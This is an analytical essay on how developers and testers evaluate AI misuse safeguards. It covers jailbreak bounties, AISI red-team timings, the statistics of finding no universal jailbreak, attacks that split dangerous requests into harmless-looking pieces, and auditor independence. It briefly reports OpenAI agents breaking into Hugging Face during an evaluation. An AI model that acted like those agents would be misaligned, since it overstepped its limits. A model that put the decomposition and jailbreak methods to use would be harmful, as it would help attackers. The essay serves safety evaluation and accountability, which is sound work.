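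| 55.5% on virology troubleshooting | The model needs strong biology safeguards | Whether its safeguards are strong |
| No hacking tasks solved with one jailbreak after fixes | The fixes stopped that jailbreak | Whether others work |

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Some tests labelled "safety" mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 100% means the rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

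About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge, 81.2% for a test of avoiding common misconceptions and 78.7% for a test of how well answers match human preferences. A developer could improve these scores by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although that part mainly reflects capability.

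The relationship was reversed for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Ren and colleagues scored it so that less knowledge counted as safer, and found correlations with capability between −81% and −88%. A larger model could therefore score as safer on the test of moral knowledge while knowing more that would help an attacker.

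Ren and colleagues' criticism applies less to jailbreak tests, whose correlations with general ability were between −28% and −43%. Those tests measure something other than general ability, but they warn that this alone doesn't make a benchmark good. The study compared 2024 chat models such as Llama 3, not products protected by classifiers and account bans.

Researchers don't always separate tests of refusal from tests of knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists WMDP among "refusal benchmarks", meaning sets of questions that a safe model should always refuse. But a model can do badly on WMDP because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answers. The difference matters because a jailbreak may overcome a refusal, but it can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

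Refusal tests also miss harmful knowledge that people piece together from permitted answers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) used a small AI model to gather information from a larger one, with a safety filter on inputs and outputs. Using WMDP questions that the filter classed as unsafe, they compared a standard jailbreak with an approach that relied on the larger model's permitted answers.

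Instead of counting refusals, they measured how much more confident the small model became in the correct answer:

leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

On biology questions, the permitted answers leaked an average of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. Assuming natural logarithms, a person who starts with a one-in-four guess would reach roughly 81% confidence at 0.95 and 55% at 0.43. The permitted answers also triggered fewer filter alarms, about 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, in attacks that typically took six exchanges. On chemistry questions the leakage gap was smaller, 0.48 compared with 0.32, and could have been due to chance. With a different small model, the permitted answers leaked significantly more in both subjects.

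A test that checked each answer separately would have counted most of these exchanges as successes for the safeguards. But the experiment used multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right answer is far from making a weapon. It also used a single filter that judged one message at a time, whereas OpenAI says it has systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence guaranteeing a limit on this kind of leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. OpenAI's biology results for Sol may reflect a similar trade-off in refusal training. Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave safe answers to slightly fewer severe requests.

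More recent work has found leaks of private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that correctly refused to reveal a secret still leaked it through harmless answers, letting an attacker recover full Social Security numbers from assistants running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When an offensive answer is taken for a catastrophic failure

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat an embarrassing output as proof that the safeguards against mass harm have failed. Sol's gore score, for example, covers graphic content under OpenAI's gore policy. It doesn't cover help with violence, which OpenAI tests separately, and it doesn't measure the classifiers for biology and hacking. It would be misleading to write, based on that score, that OpenAI's model "fails three safety tests in ten".

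Accurate news coverage can still lead readers to treat a safeguard failure for one kind of harm as evidence about another. The New York Times article on weak safety controls discusses bomb instructions, a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party and attacks on computer networks, all as failures of "guardrails". These examples show that people can get past refusal training, but not that every company's protections against biological weapons are equally weak, because some companies add classifiers for those requests. The article also includes a report that chatbots told biosecurity experts how to release deadly pathogens, which is more relevant to biological weapons than the political campaign is. The dispute over outputs posted after Fable 5's launch also raised the question of what kind of harm an output shows.

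### Where the two overlap

Developers use refusal training against both hate speech and malware, so brand safety and protection against catastrophic misuse partly overlap. A weakness in that training might show up first in a category where failures do little damage. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument about gore in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the system card. He doesn't mind the gore itself but treats the low score as a "canary", asking what else is going wrong if OpenAI can't control it. He is less worried about jailbreaks that produce hateful statements, as long as these are rare in practice.

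How much a failure on gore reveals about biology safeguards depends on which safeguards the two kinds of request share. Both meet the model's refusal training, so a failure on gore is a reason to check that training in other areas. But OpenAI's real-time monitoring for severe harm first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so a gory story would normally provide no evidence about that monitoring. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, to make the two less likely to fail together.

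The scores for the GPT-5.6 family give little support to the canary argument. Luna, the smallest model, did worse than Sol on gore (0.585 against 0.708) but about as well on severe biology requests (0.946 against 0.943) and slightly better on dual-use ones (0.926 against 0.911). Three models from one developer are too few to show whether the argument holds in general. Still, testing a model's biology safeguards directly would reveal more about them than seeing the model produce something vile.

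## Whether "no universal jailbreak found" shows enough

Developers who test their safeguards directly against dangerous requests most want to report that they found nothing. Anthropic, for example, stated that its bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A short calculation shows that finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours rules out less than most readers would guess. Even that result holds only if real attackers resemble the testers, which they often don't.

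### How it became the bar

Someone eventually gets a forbidden answer out of almost any model, so no developer could meet a standard of "no jailbreaks". Anthropic's researchers set the more attainable goal of stopping universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines as prompting strategies that systematically get past safeguards and let people carry out harmful processes that need many exchanges with the model. Anthropic offered outsiders money for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of trying.

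Other developers now look for universal jailbreaks too. OpenAI's bug bounty for GPT-5.5 invited selected researchers to submit them, according to an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT 5.5*. Starting on June 3, four private testing organisations spent over a month testing GPT-5.6, mainly for universal jailbreaks. Neither company promises that none exist. OpenAI thinks it "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model" and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort.

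Safety testing concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the worst harms take many steps. OpenAI argues that if an attacker needs a fresh jailbreak for each of the dozens or hundreds of exchanges in a serious hack, "the cost to the attacker increases exponentially".

That is true only if a failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges, and each attempt at an exchange has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the first refusal ends the attack, the attacker finishes about 0.5% of the time. If they can simply retry the refused exchange, they need about 56 attempts on average instead of 50. The effort of making a separate jailbreak for each step then grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially, though it may still be a lot of work. So OpenAI's argument depends on its monitoring and account bans, because they make a refusal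 set the attacker back.

### What counts as universal

Testers use "universal jailbreak" in somewhat different senses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has probably attacked more companies' safeguards than any other public body, has itself defined the term in two ways. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. Elsewhere AISI has described them as working across "a range of harmful request categories", which is a higher standard. An attack that worked on every biology question and nothing else would meet the December definition but might not meet the other. The December definition fits the report's measurements better, because the report gives separate attack times for biology requests and for other requests.

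| Tester | What counts as universal | A find that would fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2025 bounty | One strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten set questions | Eight answers out of ten |
| OpenAI's private testers, 2026 | One attack that produces forbidden output on several set examples, which OpenAI then tries on long hacking tasks | An attack that works on one example |
| AISI, December 2025 | One attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model | An attack that works on one narrow request |

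The stricter the definition of a universal jailbreak, the easier it is to report that none was found. Someone who got detailed answers to eight of Anthropic's ten questions would have learned a great deal, yet the company could still have reported no universal jailbreak. Under a looser definition, finding none is a stronger result, but a reported jailbreak may be less useful to an attacker than it sounds. To address this, OpenAI first checks whether an attack succeeds on several examples, then whether it still works on long tasks.

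### What a blank search rules out

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour of work, with every hour as likely to produce one as any other.
2. The chance that T hours produce none is then e^(−rT). If the rate is one find per 1,000 hours, for example, 1,000 hours will produce nothing 37% of the time.
3. Now look for the rate at which a blank search would be a one-in-twenty surprise, which means solving e^(−rT) = 0.05.
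4. Taking logarithms gives rT ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/T.

If testers find nothing in T = 1,000 hours, then r = 3/T is 0.003 finds per hour, or one every 333 hours. Any higher rate would have produced at least one find more than 95% of the time, so r is called a 95% upper limit. The true rate could be far lower.

Still, 333 hours isn't much. One person working full time could put in that many in about eight weeks, and a team of ten in less than one. If 5,000 curious customers each spent an hour trying, a rate of one find per 333 hours would mean about 15 finds. To rule out anything more frequent than one find in 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without a find.

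Anthropic's 3,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak were consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. In February 2025, it opened a newer version of the system, which refused fewer harmless requests, to public testing for a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The newer version may have been weaker, but even an identical one could easily have been jailbroken, because the earlier result was consistent with almost four finds in that many hours.

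Counting attempts instead of hours can give a different impression. Participants in the Fable 5 bounty made about 100,000 attempts, so the same rule gives an upper limit of three finds per 100,000 attempts. At that limit, an automated attacker making 10,000 attempts an hour would need about 3.3 hours per find, if its attempts were as good as a person's and nobody closed its accounts. The 2,000 failed submissions in the private competition, which targeted Fable 5 itself, are consistent with a success rate as high as about one in 667.

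### Where real attackers differ from testers

The weak point in the calculation is its first step. Universal jailbreaks aren't found at a steady rate, mainly because people differ so much in skill. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 bounty hours came from people skilled enough to have a real chance. The upper limit on their rate is then 3/20 per hour, or about one jailbreak every seven hours. The same unsuccessful search that seemed to rule out anything faster than eight weeks would be compatible with an expert breaking the safeguards in a working day.

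AISI's experts needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. At that rate, even 50 hours of searching would have only about a one-in-4,000 chance of finding none. So either the bounty hours were much less productive than AISI's, or Fable 5 was much better protected than GPT-5.5. Both are probably true to some extent, since AISI spent days on Fable 5 and reported only partial success.

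Attack methods also improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of testing done before such a technique exists are weak evidence of how the safeguards will perform afterwards.

Attackers share what they find, and this matters more than the rate itself. Once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone else can copy it without searching for one. A developer whose model is open to the public therefore has to worry about how soon the first of thousands of people finds a jailbreak and shares it.

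The safeguards change too. After Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, the hours that testers had spent on the June version no longer applied to the product on sale. Developers can rerun old attacks after each change, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company does this for its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra. These reruns show whether known jailbreaks still fail, but not how often people will find new ones.

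OpenAI gave its private testers the same kind of inside information that AISI had, which criminals lack. An hour of their testing should therefore count for more than an hour in a public bounty. If they found no universal jailbreak, that would be much stronger evidence in the developer's favour than anything either company has published.

### AISI's record

AISI has yet to report a search that found no universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 report, it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. It had by then studied more than 30 advanced systems by various methods, but it didn't say how many of those systems' safeguards it had tested.

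| System | Type of misuse | Expert time AISI needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier of two leading systems from 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes, using an attack already in public |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biology | Over 7 hours, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | A few hours for single questions, then about two days for unreliable progress on attacks with several steps |
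| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

The widely repeated figure of a 40-fold improvement in six months comes from the two biology results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported "huge strides" but acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable. The improvement is real, but the 40-fold figure is a weak basis for conclusions because it compares just two systems, and the 10 minutes covers only the time taken to apply an attack that someone else had already found. A fairer baseline would include the time spent inventing the attack.

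AISI's later results don't show the time needed to break safeguards continuing to rise, but they don't show a decline either, because they concern hacking, which companies had defended less heavily than biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) reports that his team needed about 5 hours to break one model's biology safeguards and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. On recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

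Davies also noted that his team gets better as the defenses do, so safeguards could have improved even if the time stayed at six or seven hours. He called his measure "pretty rough", and he thinks developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

He credits the gains to companies' investment in defenses rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't treat a model's intelligence as evidence that its safeguards will hold.

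### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the automated search

OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that AISI's jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking whether the final setup worked. In this case the press did report the missing check, in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

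A reader of the card could still miss it. In the next paragraph OpenAI says that at launch "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked". Other outside testers ran those campaigns, and OpenAI describes them separately from AISI's work, so the sentence doesn't establish that AISI's jailbreak had stopped working.

AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, but OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were, how many jailbreaks AISI found or how long the slowest one took, so outsiders can't calculate a jailbreak rate. The result does rule out any claim that experts tested GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards and found no jailbreaks.

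OpenAI's automated search used 700,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's A100 chips, which would take a single chip about 80 years. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with AISI's few hours per jailbreak, because a chip-hour may cover thousands of poor guesses or a few good ones. The search also found the jailbreak that solved 10% of the hacking tasks until OpenAI's fixes stopped it.

AISI's jailbreaks, by contrast, appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI attacked the system before or after those fixes, and AISI had inside information, so the comparison can't show that human experts beat the machine search. It does show that an expert can find a jailbreak in an afternoon even when the developer also runs a very large search. The computing figure is weak evidence about how much was left to find, though it is good evidence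 that OpenAI tried hard.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the model as significantly more robust over longer tasks. Cutting the failure rate from 41% to 8.5% is a large gain for the model's own training. But these rates are averages, and an attacker needs only the most effective attack. If the tests consisted of 12 equally common attacks, one could succeed every time and the model would still refuse about 92% of requests by always stopping the other 11.

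### What happened to earlier defenses

Researchers had been drawing false comfort from failed attacks for years before chatbots became popular. In image recognition, small changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make a program mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against such changes from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Each was supposed to hold even against an attacker who knew exactly how the system worked. Seven of the nine hid the signal that standard attack programs relied on but left the underlying weakness in place. Attacks designed for these defenses broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

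The original teams failed to break the defenses because of the tool they used, and they could have run their attack programs for another thousand hours and still found nothing. The 3/T rule can't account for this because it counts every hour without a successful attack as evidence, including hours spent on a method that could never have worked.

The pattern held for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in the material a model reads. They adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero.

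A developer could fairly object that these defenses were mostly research prototypes, often tested by their own inventors with standard attacks, and that they had no monitoring team to ban attackers. A bounty that pays outsiders to invent their own attacks avoids the worst of these mistakes. The history is still a reason to start out skeptical of any defense that has survived only its inventor's tests, and to ask whether the people who failed to break it had designed their attacks for it.

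### What the bar lets through

A model with no universal jailbreak could still help people do harm, most obviously through narrow jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks matter because some attacks take hundreds of exchanges, but many crimes don't. Someone who wants one convincing extortion letter or one working piece of malware only needs to get past the safeguards once. Even in biology, an expert stuck at a single step might gain more from one good answer than a beginner would from fifty. OpenAI says it is comparatively unconcerned about jailbreaks for individual hacking tasks. That makes sense for its most severe scenarios, but less sense for the small, badly funded groups it also wants to stop.

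People can also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, which worked better than a standard jailbreak in Glukhov and colleagues' biology tests. A bounty would not count this, because the attacker never breaks a safeguard. AISI has also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories their developers were defending.

The bar also applies only to the areas testers examine. If a company focuses its classifiers and testing on biology, "no universal jailbreak found" may be accurate for biology while a tester could break the same model's other safeguards in minutes. The approach assumes that the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies people already have.

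### When the bar asks too much

If applied literally, this standard would have ruled out every system AISI had tested by the end of 2025. Someone who thinks the remaining risk is catastrophic may accept that and say none of those systems should have been on sale. Anyone else needs a standard that only some systems can meet.

Finding a jailbreak also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. AISI's experts work on these attacks full time, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar one. It also cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, which may not reflect the real risk, because the answers could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. An ordinary attacker who triggers the classifiers hundreds of times while experimenting may lose their account long before succeeding.

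AISI also argues for imperfect safeguards on the grounds that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available from systems with no safeguards. Strong safeguards on today's best models give governments and companies time to strengthen other defenses before that happens. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a safeguard only needs to hold off most attackers for a year or two. The argument is sound as long as governments and companies do strengthen those defenses in that time.

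If safeguards are judged by how much effort attacks take and whether they are detected, the useful numbers are how often attackers find a universal jailbreak and how long each one lasts before the developer fixes it. Suppose attackers find one every ten days on average and each works for two days. At least one would then be working about 18% of the time. That might be tolerable for safeguards against fraud but alarming for safeguards against the development of a pathogen. Cutting the repair time to five hours would reduce the share to about 2%, even if attackers found jailbreaks just as often.

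Some testers already report cost, as FAR.AI does on its leaderboard, and severity scales for jailbreaks account for what an attacker gains. Detection is harder to judge from outside. A jailbreak may last for hours if its finder posts it online, but it could last for months if a careful criminal keeps it secret. OpenAI has a round-the-clock team to respond to new finds, and its GPT-5.6 card describes how it reviews suspicious accounts. But the card gives no figures for how quickly those reviews catch misusers or how many they miss. Until developers publish such figures, outsiders can't check the argument that a universal jailbreak matters less because the company would notice it.

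## Who checks the claim, and on what terms

Most of the evidence behind a safeguard claim comes from the company making it. According to the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran most of the model's evaluations itself and treats outside evaluators' findings as one input to its launch decisions. Outsiders can correct a company's optimism only if they know what the safeguards are meant to achieve and can see enough of the system to tell whether the safeguards achieve it.

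### The steps of an audit

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour by the model, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others working over time.
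3. Collect evidence from human attackers, automated attacks and fixed sets of test requests, on single safeguards or on the whole system. Outsiders should gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular retests, because attackers invent new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down why, show the reasoning to outsiders and, where possible, publish a redacted version.

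A usage policy might forbid customers to launch cyberattacks. AISI would have the developer turn that rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent customers from launching them, and then specify the kind of attacker the safeguards must stop. A tester can't check a rule about what customers are allowed to do, but can check whether a lone criminal with a month to try gets past the safeguards.

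Fable 5.1 shows why testers need to examine each layer of protection as well as the finished product. Without its extra safeguards or any background instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful test requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. It also did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic says the other layers helped make up for this. A tester who attacked only the finished product could therefore miss the weaker layer, but testing the model alone would reveal nothing about the classifiers.

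AISI's steps don't include a pass mark. A developer could follow all five, set itself an easy requirement and meet it.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set a limit on the expected harm its protected model adds, such as deaths per year, and try to show that the model stays below it. In its hypothetical example, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

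Experts first write a set of requests that a novice trying to cause harm would need the model to answer. Skilled testers then try to get those answers, and the developer scores each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. The scores give a curve for each tester that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

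The developer then needs to know whether the extra time would put attackers off. Experts estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent, both with no AI model and with an unprotected one, and how long people would be willing to keep trying. The annual risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. Safeguards change p(t) by delaying the attacker. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time from the testers' curves, and the chance of success after them is the same. The model's uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

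In an invented example, people make 20 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 300 requests, or 60 days at five a day, with an unprotected model. Evading the safeguards adds 90 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 200 | 2% | 40 |
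| Unprotected model | 60 | 40% | 800 |
| Protected model | 150 | 5% | 100 |

The unprotected model adds 760 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 60, so a developer with a limit of 100 could release the protected model. But if 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 150 days, the protected model would add 160 deaths and the developer would have to hold it back. The testers' results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on a guess about how long attackers would persist, made without interviewing any of them.

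Clymer and colleagues concede that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They suggest leaning towards pessimistic estimates, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Unlike OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, the method at least states its guesses openly enough for critics to dispute them.

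The developer also has to plan for the safeguards failing after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Risk rose quickly but took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that always fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would stay under it. The one-month deadline is an arbitrary example and would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

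The method is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, such as a single piece of malware, because there is little evasion time to measure. It also covers only novices, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model doesn't help better-funded groups. In the worked case, that evidence is expert judgment of the model's test results. Showing this could be hard, since according to Anthropic's June card a determined state had a significant chance of getting access to the model's biological abilities.

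### Terms that decide what an audit is worth

Developers generally choose their own testers, so the first thing to check is whether the two have other ties. A commercial tie gives the tester a reason to go easy, though it doesn't make a finding wrong. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

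What testers can learn depends on the access they are given. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. This access is well suited to finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the public product resists attack. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure capability. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they tested it with the safeguards off.

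Testers also need time. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after flagging gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. That investigation concerned agents acting on their own, but a tester of misuse safeguards with two days would face the same problem.

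Which version testers attack matters as much as how many hours they spend. Testers spent most of the Fable 5 bounty hours attacking Opus 4.8, and AISI was unable to confirm that OpenAI's final GPT-5.5 safeguards worked.

Developers can also restrict what a tester publishes. METR discloses at the start of its GPT-5.6 Sol post that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

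Testers may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the company's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redactions. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access will often feel that pressure, whatever the contract says.

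Finally, someone has to decide whether a bad result stops the release. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer follows a rule not to release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". A tester who has no say in the decision can still have influence by publishing, so the publication terms matter more.

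### Fable 5's safeguards after the June tests

Even a good audit covers only the product that existed at the time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Axios reported that the company said then that it was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to block fewer harmless requests later. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

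The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but did not say how often it fails to. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* repeated the 85% figure and the list of topics still blocked, and also gave no miss rate.

The fallback figure doesn't measure the miss rate. If the June classifier flagged 10,000 requests, of which ten were dangerous, an 85% cut would leave 1,500 flagged, whether those included all ten dangerous requests or none. Anthropic may well have measured the misses, since it checked that the classifier still worked, but the only indication readers have is the word "generally".

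The fallback model had also changed. In June, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August blocked biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable's biological ability and can't help a malicious user as much. Still, June's evidence came from tests of a different classifier and a different fallback model.

Anthropic published much more about the cyber changes in Fable 5.1. The new version lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. It also interferes less with defensive work such as patching known flaws. The new classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. That is reassuring about those requests, but the set must leave out the source-code searches that Anthropic now allows, so the score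 doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 blocks everything Fable 5 did.

Anthropic also reran its automated attacker, which gets 400 calls to the model per task and can go back and try another approach when blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Three outside groups tested the new version too:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
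| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions | No working exploits, and useful answers to two dual-use questions |

By the 3/T rule, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of testing are consistent with about one universal jailbreak every 25 hours. Its partial successes are more informative. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them without seeing the goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added nothing. Someone could test that prediction by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone.

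Anthropic concludes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". On its severity scale, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that offers high uplift. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might therefore not be rated critical. Anthropic said it was deploying Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, which could mean the June safeguards or the looser August ones.

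### Bug bounties and silence

Much of what the public hears about safeguards comes from bug bounties, and the people best placed to dispute the results often can't speak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology and chemistry program bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent, and that OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, findings and communications. Someone who finds a jailbreak may not even be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

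Developers also grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts companies to understate severity, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside attack. The two don't document a case of a company wrongly downgrading a jailbreak, and the NDAs would make one hard to document. A bounty result of "no universal jailbreaks found" is therefore the developer's own judgment, and a participant who disagrees may be unable to say so.

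Both men have a stake in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies that run bounties at least read the reports they receive. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

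Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Criminals can copy a jailbreak that is published before the company fixes it, and full prompts or dangerous answers may be unsafe to publish at any time. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that, since some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear a written record of known flaws could help someone sue them, though the evidence is indirect.

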